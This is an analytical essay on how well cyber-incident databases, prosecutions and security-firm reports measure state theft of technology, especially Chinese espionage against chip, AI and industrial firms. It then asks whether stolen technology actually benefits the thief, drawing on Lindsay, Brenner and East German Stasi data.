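Because the dataset covers only rival states, it can miss thefts from technology firms. For example, it would leave out a Chinese theft from a Dutch chip company unless the researchers considered China and the Netherlands active rivals.

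The Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Operations Tracker* lists publicly known operations since 2005 by hackers whom researchers suspect of working for or with a state. It had nearly 200 incidents at launch, according to the Council's *CFR Tracker Documents Rise in States Sponsoring Cyberattacks*, and 147 for 2022 alone, according to Hoaxlines' *CFR Cyber Operations Tracker lists 147 operations for 2022* (2023). Most of the 76 operations it lists for 2019 were espionage.

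The largest of the three is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), led by Heidelberg University. Its *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* lists 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Under the rules in its codebook (EuRepoC 2023), the dataset includes hacking by states, by groups with political goals, and by anyone who attacks a political target or critical infrastructure. It includes a failed attempt only if the hackers got into the network.

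| Database | Years | What it includes | Incidents | Share that is espionage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valeriano and Maness | 2000–2020 | Operations between rival states | 433 | 61% |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Since 2005 | Publicly known operations by suspected state hackers | Nearly 200 at launch; 147 for 2022 alone | Most of the 76 operations in 2019 |
| EuRepoC | 2000–2024 | Hacking by states or for political goals, and attacks on political targets or critical infrastructure | 3,416 | No such category; 32% of the operations recorded in 2023 involved data theft |

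EuRepoC has no category for espionage because its researchers classify what hackers did, such as stealing data or disrupting a service, rather than why they did it. *2023 Cyber Activity Balance* (Bund, Zettl-Schabath and colleagues, 2024) reports that hackers stole data without publishing it in 32 percent of the 895 operations EuRepoC recorded in 2023, and stole and published data in another 12 percent. The 32 percent includes thefts of customer records by criminals.

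It is hard to narrow this down to technology firms. EuRepoC's codebook puts a company under "corporate targets" only if it isn't part of critical infrastructure, so a chip maker might appear under critical manufacturing, a cloud company under digital providers, and an aircraft designer under the defense industry. The codebook distinguishes sensitive from non-sensitive data, but not trade secrets from other sensitive data such as medical records.

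The share of espionage depends heavily on what else a database includes. Verizon's *2020–2021 Cyber-Espionage Report* covers about 16,000 breaches of all kinds, most of them ordinary crime or mistakes, and only 10 percent were espionage. This is compatible with Valeriano and Maness's 61 percent because states mostly spy when they hack each other, but most people who break into computers aren't working for a state.

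### Thefts that nobody notices

Bund and colleagues measured how long hacking stays hidden by comparing the date hackers first got in with the date the operation became public. The average gap was 2 months for disruption, 7.7 months for data theft, and 12.8 months for break-ins with no visible misuse.

These averages cover only operations that were discovered, so they understate how long thefts stay hidden. Even if half of all thefts were never discovered, the measured average would still be 7.7 months. The duration of espionage cases is also often unknown. Verizon's chart of how long such breaches went unnoticed covers 125 of them, although espionage makes up 10 percent of its sample, or about 1,600 cases.

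Even after a theft is discovered, the victim may not know who committed it. Of the operations that Bund and colleagues reviewed, 35 percent had no known attacker, and another 26 percent came from attackers whose country was unknown. A count of thefts by states can include only operations from the rest.

The number of operations also differs from the number of victims. *Here to stay* (MERICS, 2023), a study from a Berlin think tank that specializes in China, used EuRepoC's data to count 240 cyberattacks from China between 2005 and 2023, with 1,120 victims. But it also cites an estimate that one of those attacks, on Microsoft's email software in 2021, affected 250,000 targets, most of which can't be included in the 1,120.

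Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp (2026), in *2025 Cyber Activity Balance*, give the same reason for treating EuRepoC's more recent figures for China with caution. They attribute 34 operations to China in 2025, only four of which hit EU members. When a Chinese campaign targets everyone who uses a certain product, reports often don't name the victims, so EuRepoC counts it as a single operation. They also suspect that some Chinese state hackers now pose as criminals seeking a ransom. They conclude that the real number of victims is "probably strongly masked", although they allow that China may be showing restraint in Europe.

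MERICS found that 78 percent of Chinese attacks aimed at data theft. In Bund and colleagues' figures for 2023, only 17 of 38 operations by Chinese state or state-linked groups involved data theft, while 22 involved a break-in with no visible misuse. Some of those break-ins may have been thefts that investigators couldn't see, and others may have been preparations for sabotage, which is how Bund and colleagues interpret the pattern.

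Changes in which incidents a database counts can make hacking appear to increase. In March 2023 EuRepoC began to include all attacks on critical infrastructure, even those with no political link. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing April 2023* (2024) gives this as the main reason for a striking rise in its monthly count that spring.

### Thefts that Western companies report

Most public evidence about hacking comes from companies, many of them American, that sell protection against it. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay studied what these companies choose to publish in *A tale of two cybers* (2021), using 629 public reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centers. They argue that the companies' reports are largely advertising, so companies prefer cases with a new method, a famous victim or a notorious attacker.

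Only 13 percent of the companies' reports mentioned an attack on civil society, such as journalists or activists, who can rarely afford expensive security. When the companies attributed such an attack to a state, they named China, Russia or Iran 88 percent of the time. More than half of the operations that the independent centers traced to a state came from other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico.

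Security firms want to impress rich corporate customers, so their reports probably make corporate espionage look like a larger share of all spying than it is. The reports may still undercount thefts from companies, because a firm may keep a client's embarrassing loss secret or consider a theft too ordinary to write about.

American spying hardly appears in EuRepoC's data. Bund and colleagues list five operations by the American state in 2023, and the FBI carried out four of them to disrupt criminal or foreign hackers. This low count does not mean that the NSA was inactive for most of the year. The Council on Foreign Relations admits that its own tracker overcounts incidents in countries where people speak or publish in English, which helps explain why most of the victims it lists are in places like the United States, Britain and India.

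One of the best-documented American cases became public only because of a leak. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the NSA had entered the servers of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and copied emails and product source code. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's ties to the Chinese military and to spy on people who used its equipment. American officials said they didn't pass such information to American companies.

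### Google, Mandiant and the 2014 indictment

In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems the month before and stolen intellectual property. It said they had also attacked at least twenty other large companies and tried to read the email of Chinese human rights activists. The New York Times later reported that the stolen material included source code for the system that controlled users' passwords. Google's announcement was unusually good evidence of a theft, because the company had little to gain from making it. The evidence that the Chinese government was responsible was less direct, and China denied involvement.

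The hackers seem to have had mixed motives. The Washington Post reported in 2013 that they had also reached a database of American court orders for surveillance. That database could have shown China which of its agents the United States was watching. So a single break-in at a technology firm could serve political repression, counterintelligence and the theft of code.

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published much broader evidence about a group it called APT1, which it said had stolen data from at least 141 organizations in 20 industries since 2006. Information technology was among the industries it hit most often. According to Mandiant, the group took blueprints, manufacturing processes, test results, business plans and emails. It stayed in a victim's network for 356 days on average, and took 6.5 terabytes from one organization in ten months.

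Mandiant traced the group to the Shanghai neighborhood where Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had its headquarters, and concluded that the group was probably the unit itself. The only alternative it could think of was that another large, secret organization of Chinese speakers was running the same kind of operation next door. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) recounts that China's foreign ministry called the accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional", while Dianne Feinstein, the chairwoman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the findings "essentially correct". FireEye, another security company, had bought Mandiant by then.

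In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five officers of the same unit, the first time the United States had charged employees of a foreign government with hacking for commercial gain. The victims were five companies and a labor union. Prosecutors said one officer had copied Westinghouse's designs for nuclear plant pipes while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. The hackers also allegedly took production and cost data from SolarWorld, a solar panel maker, along with its legal strategy in a trade dispute.

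Only some of the stolen information was technology. A rival who knows SolarWorld's costs can undercut its prices without learning how to make a better solar panel. The officers never stood trial, so no court tested the evidence. But prosecutors named the people, the victims and the dates, which is far more detail than the survey-based loss estimates provided.

In another case from that year, prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, with helping hackers in China steal American contractors' data on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Su pleaded guilty in 2016.

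### The 2015 pledge as a test

On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property through hacking to give its companies an advantage. If the Chinese government controlled much of the hacking and meant to keep its promise, the number of break-ins should have fallen afterwards.

Chinese intrusions did fall, but the decline began more than a year too early to have been started by the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China on commercial cyber espionage. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of being based in China or supporting its interests, and found 262 network intrusions by these groups from early 2013 to mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that more than 70 intrusions were active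 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the drop at 90 percent in two years.

The decline began in mid-2014, so the pledge can't have started it. But the negotiations may have accelerated it, since Reuters reports that the steepest drop came in the summer before the two presidents met. FireEye suggests China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

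American pressure may also have caused the decline, which started around the time of the indictment. In 2015 the Obama administration threatened sanctions. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, also credited the embarrassment caused by Mandiant's report. Mandia had founded Mandiant, so he had some interest in this explanation.

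The cause may also have been domestic. Xi was reorganizing the military, bringing its hackers under tighter control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Some officers may have been stealing for companies on the side, which would have given Xi reason to stop them.

These changes came so close together that we can't separate their effects using the totals. The behavior of individual groups is a little more informative, and it doesn't look like the result of a single order to stop. FireEye found no sign of a coordinated change. One group that broke into chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States used the same tools and infrastructure from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another apparently stopped attacking American organizations but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan.

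The decline may only mean that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye relied on what it found at its customers and through its products, so it would have missed hackers who switched to other victims or quieter methods. Its counts for the latest months were also probably too low. If thefts take an average of 7.7 months to be discovered, a report published in June 2016 would miss many break-ins from that May. This delay could exaggerate the end of the decline, but it is a poor explanation for a fall that began two years earlier.

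Some hacking of technology firms continued after the pledge. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, said in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had since tried to enter the networks of seven customers, five of them technology companies. The first attempt came the day after the agreement. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016.

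In those break-ins, FireEye observed hackers at three companies collecting or packaging files about navigation software and military technology, apparently to take them away, but it didn't report seeing the files leave. It also noted that navigation technology could be useful to both an army and a company, which matters because spying for the army would not have broken the pledge.

A clearer case came in 2017, when American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking Trimble, an American maker of positioning technology. They said the hackers took at least 275 megabytes of data between December 2015 and March 2016, including trade secrets about a product that would help phones find their location more accurately. The prosecutors didn't accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so even this case doesn't prove that China broke its promise.

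CNAS's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) found fairly limited evidence of Chinese hacking that blatantly violated the agreement's terms. It noted that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to use hackers whose work it could deny. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two more men over a campaign that had reached more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. This time the prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

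The pledge is therefore weak evidence about what makes China stop, but better evidence that Chinese intrusions had been frequent, since one security company saw more than 70 active intrusions in a single month.

### Chip companies

Semiconductor firms appear repeatedly in the public record. In April and May 2016, FireEye found three suspected Chinese groups in the networks of four companies that made chips or the chemicals for them, but didn't see them take data. Chinese groups had stolen data from other chip companies before, most recently in July 2015.

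The Taiwanese security company CyCraft reported in 2020 that hackers had broken into at least seven chip companies in Taiwan over the previous two years. They were looking for source code, software tools and chip designs. CyCraft thought the hackers were Chinese, based partly on their language and working hours.

The public learned of another intrusion in 2023, when the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that the same group had been inside the computer systems of NXP, a large Dutch chip company, from late 2017 to early 2020 and had taken chip designs. NXP, which makes some of the world's most sophisticated security chips, found out only after the hackers broke into a Dutch airline and investigators noticed a connection to NXP's network. The company acknowledged a theft of intellectual property but said it had caused no material damage.

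In July 2025 the security company Proofpoint described three groups with suspected links to China that had targeted Taiwan's chip industry that spring, including companies that design and manufacture chips. Proofpoint reported attempts, so its findings show interest in the industry but not how much anyone stole.

Many of the best-known chip cases involve employees rather than hackers. In 2018 American prosecutors accused the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC and Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed company, of conspiring to steal memory chip designs from the American company Micron. Former Micron employees had allegedly taken the files to UMC. UMC pleaded guilty to receiving a stolen trade secret and paid a $60 million fine, but in 2024 a judge acquitted Jinhua for lack of evidence. The court cases established the theft much more firmly than Jinhua's role in it.

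South Korean prosecutors made a similar accusation in December 2025, when they indicted ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese company with state investment. They said one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand. A database of cyber incidents would not include a theft like that.

The suspects aren't always foreign rivals. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with stealing secrets about the most advanced chips made by TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of TSMC, though the target and the technology might have suggested China.

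### Insiders at AI developers

The clearest case at an AI developer also involves an employee, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account. The documents described Google's specialized AI chips, the systems built around them and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, but they didn't include model weights.

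While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Google began investigating in late 2023, after learning that Ding had presented the second company to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The Justice Department called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

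Under American law, economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government or an organization it controls. Prosecutors pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent program, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the world's best. The jury accepted that Ding intended to benefit the state, but the verdict doesn't establish that the Chinese government recruited him or asked for the files.

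This is still stronger evidence than in most of the hacking cases, because defense lawyers challenged it at trial. They argued that thousands of Google employees could read the documents and that Google hadn't protected them as trade secrets, but the jury disagreed.

### Network intrusions at AI developers

There is less public evidence of hacking. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the public or the FBI. The theft stayed secret for more than a year, until someone talked to a reporter.

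State hackers have at least tried to steal from technology firms. In October 2024 OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had targeted its employees earlier that year without success. Proofpoint had described a similar campaign in May 2024 against fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organization.

As of early December 2026, no government or AI developer had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. Weights have leaked in other ways. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta shared them with approved researchers. In 2024 the French company Mistral said an employee of one of its customers had leaked an early model. No state hacker is known to have been involved in either case.

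The lack of a confirmed theft of model weights is some evidence that such thefts are rare, because only a few companies have leading models and many people are watching them. But this evidence is weaker than it may seem, because NXP's intruders went unnoticed for two years and OpenAI chose not to announce a break-in it knew about. A government that stole a model's weights could also run them secretly on its own computers.

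### Distillation

The largest numbers in the debate about AI theft come from distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

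DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, therefore accounted for about 1 percent of the total. It did not necessarily gain the least, since a few well-chosen questions can be worth more than many ordinary ones. Anthropic said that DeepSeek's questions concentrated on reasoning and on finding safe ways to answer politically sensitive questions. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic discovered it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day.

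Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot's case, some of those details matched the public profiles of senior employees. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government had directed the companies.

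The joint advisory of September 2026 extended the accusation to six Chinese companies, and China denied it. Even if no one disputed the server records, it would still be unclear whether collecting the answers was theft.

American trade secret law doesn't make clear whether learning how a model works by asking it questions is theft. The law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, and a customer who questions a model is arguably doing that. But the law also lists misrepresentation among the improper ways of acquiring a secret, and lying about who is behind an account could qualify. It is also unclear whether an answer sold to millions of customers contains a secret. A breach of the developer's terms of use is easier to establish, but that would be a breach of contract rather than theft.

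Even if a court called distillation theft, distillation would still be weak evidence about hacking because it requires no break-in. The companies' success shows that developers have trouble identifying their customers, but it doesn't show whether a spy could reach the servers that store the weights. Counting Anthropic's 16 million exchanges as cyber espionage would therefore make break-ins look far more common than the evidence suggests.

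If anything, large-scale distillation suggests that the companies doing it didn't have the weights. A company with its own copy of Claude could have produced as many answers as it liked without thousands of false accounts. But the distillation is weak evidence about whether the Chinese government had the weights, because an intelligence service that had stolen them might not share them with MiniMax.

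## Whether stolen technology pays off

Lindsay, a leading cyberwar skeptic, also questioned a common warning about espionage. He accepted that Chinese hackers took a great deal from Western companies, but he doubted that China gained much by it. *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (Lindsay 2015) called China's ability to absorb stolen data questionable, especially in the most competitive industries, where American companies were dominant. In the Belfer Center brief summarizing the article, he wrote that the United States was unlikely to suffer "death by a thousand cuts through industrial espionage".

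Lindsay's forecast that the United States would withstand the spying depends partly on China failing to absorb the technology it stole. But he also thought the costs of spying were small compared with what both countries earned from trade and an open internet, and he worried more that China would shut companies such as IBM and Microsoft out of its market. His forecast could therefore be right even if he was wrong about absorption.

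### From a stolen file to a product

Lindsay and Cheung (2015) argue in *From Exploitation to Innovation* that a thief has to acquire knowledge, absorb it and then apply it in competition with others, and can fail at any stage.

Suppose a government wants its industry to make hospital scanners. Acquisition means finding the right files on a foreign company's network and copying them. Absorption starts when the spies, who probably know nothing about scanners, pass the files to somebody who does. The spies may hesitate to share the files, because word of the theft is more likely to get out if more people see them. Engineers then have to translate the documents and fill in whatever is missing. Application means making a scanner that hospitals will buy, and by then the original company may have released a better one.

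If a theft has to get through three stages and half fail at each, only one in eight leads to a product that sells. But a government doesn't need a high success rate if theft is cheap and a few successes are very valuable. Venture capitalists can do well with worse odds. So evidence that most stolen files go to waste doesn't prove that theft doesn't pay.

Lindsay and Cheung also suggest that relying too much on espionage may hold China back. A company that always waits for the next foreign design will stay at least one design behind, and its engineers may never learn to design something from scratch. In *Article Review 38*, a review of Lindsay's article, Pu (2015) adds that Chinese companies have more to lose from theft as they develop more technology of their own, so China should come to want stronger protection for intellectual property.

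This may be true of a company that only copies. But engineers learn from taking a good design apart, and many companies both copy and invent. Whether theft replaces a country's own research or speeds it up is an empirical question.

### Brenner's objection

In the summer of 2015, *International Security* published an exchange between Lindsay and Joel Brenner, the former counterintelligence chief. Brenner granted that some stolen technology, such as jet engines, can be hard to absorb, but he pointed out that China had also targeted solar technology, oil and gas data, and companies' negotiating plans.

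Much stolen information is far easier to use than an engine design. An energy company may spend years surveying a gas field, and a rival that reads the results before an auction knows how much to bid. In 2011 McAfee reported that hackers working from China had taken information about bids for oil and gas fields from several energy companies. A negotiating plan takes even less work to use, because a rival only has to read it.

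Kao and Tadepalli (2026) report in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* that a manager at a Chinese plant of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker, gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor. The competitor used it to undercut Orbit and didn't have to learn anything about sprinkler technology to do so.

Solar technology is somewhere in between. A solar panel has no moving parts, and manufacturers can buy much of the machinery that makes it. A company that already runs a production line might be able to adopt a stolen improvement in months.

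Brenner's examples show that thieves can profit without having to absorb much know-how, though many of the gains would be one-off because prices and bids soon go out of date.

Lindsay replied that he had never disputed the frequency or severity of the attacks on firms. He agreed that China "has advantages over Western firms". His brief had similarly noted that companies are less equipped to defend themselves than government agencies. He doubted, however, that these attacks were changing the balance between the two countries.

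To a large extent, they were answering different questions. A theft can ruin a company without making a visible difference to a national economy. Lindsay's reply successfully defends his forecast, but it also means the forecast should not reassure a company deciding how much to spend on security. Someone who cites Lindsay to show that technology firms have little to fear from Chinese hackers is attributing to him a view he explicitly rejected.

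### Why a fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

Brenner's concession about jet engines was well founded. Farley (2016) reports in *Intellectual Property, Cyber Espionage, and Military Diffusion* that Chinese copies of certain Russian jet engines, made in the 1990s and 2000s, wore out extremely quickly and were less powerful than the originals.

Farley gives several reasons why copying a weapon goes wrong. Taking apart an F-16 doesn't help a country whose factories can't make the parts. Even a country with good factories has to work out the manufacturing methods itself, because a finished part doesn't show how it was made. The copier also lacks the original designers' test results, so it may not know how much heat or strain a material can take, or even what a component is for. A country that could overcome these problems could usually design its own weapon, and would get one better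 suited to its needs.

These problems mostly affect someone who has the object but not the files. A hacker can steal manufacturing instructions and test results, and Mandiant reported that the Chinese army's hackers took both. Cyber espionage is therefore more useful than Farley's F-16 example suggests, although a thief with the files still needs skilled machinists. Farley thought copying could be worthwhile if the thief had enough information and wasn't far behind. He found that Chinese hackers targeted the subsystems that made American weapons so effective, rather than whole weapons, but he was unsure how much of the data had been used in Chinese weapons.

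Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that copying has become harder over time. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's revolutionary *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighters despite having the internet, a global economy and many stolen files. Gilli and Gilli reject the idea of an "advantage of backwardness", which holds that a country that is behind can catch up cheaply by using the leaders' research. They think modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money.

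In an essay for War on the Rocks, the Gillis explained that any one of a huge number of small, subtle faults can make a fighter fail. They cited a rate of 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines of software. A modern fighter runs on millions of lines, and each million would contain 5,900 defects to find and fix. Hardware leaves just as little room for error. Their 2019 article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, notes that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine.

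The argument about software is weaker if the thief steals a finished program, because the original developers have already fixed most of its defects. Such a program may be useless on an aircraft with different sensors and controls. But if the thief has the same hardware, or the program runs on almost any hardware, much of the difficulty disappears.

Sinovel, a Chinese wind turbine maker, bought its control systems from an American company, AMSC. In 2011 Sinovel bribed an AMSC engineer in Austria to hand over the source code, then ran it on turbines without paying for it. According to American prosecutors, AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs. A jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. Sinovel had little trouble absorbing the technology, because the code was made for its turbines and the bribed engineer adapted it. Even so, the theft didn't bring Sinovel lasting success.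 Once one of the world's largest turbine makers, it lost most of its business to other Chinese companies and left the Shanghai stock exchange in 2020.

### What East Germany gained from its spies

The best measurement of how much a country gains from stealing technology comes from *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020), which uses entries from 1970 to 1989 in a database kept by East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi. The database recorded the information that the service's informants sent from the West, and much of it survived.

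The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* links stolen information to the industries it concerned and compares their productivity with that of their West German counterparts. Industries that received more stolen information caught up faster in total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and equipment. The results were similar for output per worker.

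Twenty years of theft made East Germany noticeably more productive but left it very far behind West Germany. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank that summarized an earlier version of the research, put West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. By that figure, East German productivity was about 28 percent of the West German level, and would have been about 24 percent without the spying.

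An industry can benefit greatly from stolen technology and still be unable to compete. ITIF reports that espionage raised productivity in electronics by 41 percent, yet East Germany's electronics industry remained a disappointment. The government spent billions of marks on making its own memory chips and presented a one-megabit chip in 1988, but it never managed to mass-produce the chip at a competitive cost.

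ITIF also reports that a program costing €11 million produced billions of euros in benefits, a return of more than 500 to 1. The €11 million looks like the cost of collecting the information. It seems far too little to cover the engineers and factories needed to use it, which take most of the effort according to Lindsay and Cheung. The ratio is good evidence that the spying was cheap, but it greatly exaggerates the return on the whole process.

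The study also found that most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, so a thief can gain a lot even if most of the files it steals are useless. The benefit was greatest in industries where East Germany was already fairly close to the West. This supports Lindsay's view that a thief needs the ability to use what it steals. It also implies that theft should become more rewarding as the thief's industry improves, until there is little left to steal.

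Stolen technology could pay off more or less for modern China than it did for East Germany. Western export controls kept East German companies from buying much of the technology they wanted, so a stolen blueprint may have been their only way to get it. Chinese companies could usually buy, license or study foreign technology, which makes theft less valuable to them. But they also face real competition and have a huge home market, so they have more reason and more opportunity to turn a stolen design into a product that sells. East Germany's informants often had inside knowledge of what they passed on, while a hacker who copies a server may get far more files but much less explanation of them.

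### The forecast after a decade

Lindsay gave no date or measure for his forecast, so judging it takes some interpretation. If "death" means economic ruin, he was plainly right, because the American economy kept growing and American companies still lead the world in several of the most advanced industries, including chip design.

But Chinese industry has done much better than most readers of the 2015 brief would have expected. China now carries out more than 80 percent of every major stage of solar panel manufacturing. In 2025 the Chinese company BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars. Lindsay gave advanced fighters as his example of technology too sophisticated for China to absorb easily. By 2025 China had built hundreds of J-20 stealth fighters, had a second stealth fighter ready for its aircraft carriers, and was test-flying new tailless designs. How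 these compare with American aircraft in combat is unknown, but they are far beyond what China could build when Lindsay was writing.

This weakens one of Lindsay's reasons but does not refute his forecast, which was about the effect of theft, not the future of Chinese industry. In 2015 he could argue that China struggled to use even the foreign data it had obtained legally. That is hard to argue now that Chinese engineers design some of the world's best batteries and cars. If the East German pattern holds, a stolen file should be worth more to China today than it was in 2015, at least in industries where foreign companies are still ahead.

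Jet engines are the clearest case in Lindsay's favor. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with a campaign from 2010 to 2015 to steal data on an airliner engine that a French and an American company were developing together. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. In 2021 a jury in Ohio convicted another Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, of trying to steal General Electric's technology for engine fan blades.

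The C919, China's competitor to the Boeing 737, entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, a joint venture between General Electric and the French company Safran. In 2025, during a trade dispute, the US government suspended exports of engine technology to the C919's manufacturer for several weeks. After years of hacking and spying, China still depended on its rivals for the engine. The stolen data may have helped China develop its own engine, but that engine wasn't ready when the suspension began.

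Brenner's example is solar panels, where the evidence is harder to interpret. American prosecutors said that Chinese officers stole SolarWorld's data in 2012, and SolarWorld's German parent company filed for insolvency in 2017. But Chinese companies were already making more than half of the world's solar panels by 2012. They had bought production lines from European manufacturers, hired scientists trained in Australia, and received cheap loans and land from local governments. The theft may have hurt SolarWorld and saved its competitors some time, but it can't explain the lead they already had. Earlier, undiscovered thefts might have contributed to that lead.

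### How much of China's growth came from theft?

David Shedd and Andrew Badger, both former Defense Intelligence Agency officials, say in their book *The Great Heist* that years of spying enabled China's technological rise, according to QOSHE's *How Chinese Espionage Eroded U.S. Power* (2026). Court records can show that China stole a technology and later became good at making it, but theft was only one of several causes, as it was with stealth aircraft.

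USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a congressional commission in 2014, attributes China's better weapons mainly to improved manufacturing and to foreign technology acquired through both trade and espionage. A stolen design is useful only because the factories have improved, and the factories may have improved partly by building stolen designs. If neither manufacturing nor foreign technology would have achieved much alone, there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

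The choice of targets makes it harder to tell whether theft pays off. Spies steal in the industries that their government cares about, which it usually also supports with subsidies, research grants and protection from imports. We should therefore expect these industries to grow quickly even if the stolen files are worthless.

Kao and Tadepalli collected 164 publicly disclosed cases of economic espionage against American companies from 1995 to 2024, with China as the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. Some attempts failed. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded trade secrets to take to a new job at a Japanese rival, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. Such failures are useful for comparison because the thief wanted the technology but didn't get it. Chinese exports rose even in industries where the espionage had failed, so a study of only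 the successful thefts would have credited them with growth that would have happened anyway.

The same comparison suggests that theft badly damages its victims. Kao and Tadepalli estimate that within five years of a successful theft, the targeted companies' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Companies that thieves targeted unsuccessfully suffered no such decline. The damage was worst in industries that spend relatively little on research, which suggests that theft hurts most when a company depends on an established technology that a competitor can easily copy.

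A 40 percent fall is very large, and publicly disclosed cases may not be typical. A company is more likely to report a serious theft to the authorities than a trivial one, and prosecutors prefer cases with large losses. The failed attempts may also differ from the successful ones in more than their outcome, since a company that catches a thief in time may be better run. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that stolen secrets mostly go unused.

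American exports in the affected industries fell by 40 percent over the decade after a theft, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of the world market grew as a result. World exports in those industries fell by about 10 percent, which they take as a sign that theft destroys value rather than moving it from America to China. They warn that these industry results are less certain than those for companies.

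This may be weaker support for Lindsay than it looks, because trade figures could easily miss the thief's gains. Suppose a factory in Shanghai used to import its pumps from Ohio and now buys copies from a company across town. American and world exports fall, while Chinese exports stay the same because pumps sold within China don't count as exports. China has nevertheless gained a pump industry. Replacing imports in this way was a declared aim of Chinese industrial policy for much of the period, so the gains may be in domestic production that export figures don't count.

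Even if China gained nothing from a theft, the victim would still lose. CSINT's *Insuring the Unseen* (2025), a policy paper on insurance against cyber espionage, points out that victims bear costs even when the attackers are too "incompetent" to use what they stole.

### Lindsay's view in 2025

In *Age of Deception*, published ten years after the exchange with Brenner, Lindsay (2025) sets out a general theory of how spies and hackers succeed. He argues that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, and requires both a capable secret organization and a vulnerable institution to exploit. Most of the theory covers the acquisition stage, meaning how they get in and stay in.

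His view of the later stages has changed little. In its chapter on China, *Age of Deception* argues that espionage doesn't automatically bring an advantage, because a country needs people and institutions able to analyze and absorb what its spies collect, and that relying on stolen knowledge can create dependence. Likewise, in the book's main case study of espionage, the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were extraordinarily successful at reading German messages in the Second World War, but the Allies still had to turn what they learned into victories.

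The requirement is real, but by 2025 the more important question was how often China met it. In *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, a fairly admiring review, Healey (2026) regrets that Lindsay wrote a broad chapter on Chinese cyber power instead of a narrower study of Chinese intellectual property theft. Such a study could have traced particular stolen technologies to see whether they led to products.

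Lindsay also thinks artificial intelligence is unlikely to change the patterns he describes, because technology "did not create these patterns in the first place". Healey is unconvinced, partly because AI is helping attackers work faster. The fastest quarter of attackers in 2025 got data out of a network within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. AI may matter even more for absorbing what is stolen. Information overload was one of the main obstacles Lindsay identified in 2015, and a language model can translate, sort and summarize stolen documents far more cheaply than analysts can. But it can't supply knowledge that engineers never wrote down, or make rival ministries share their files.

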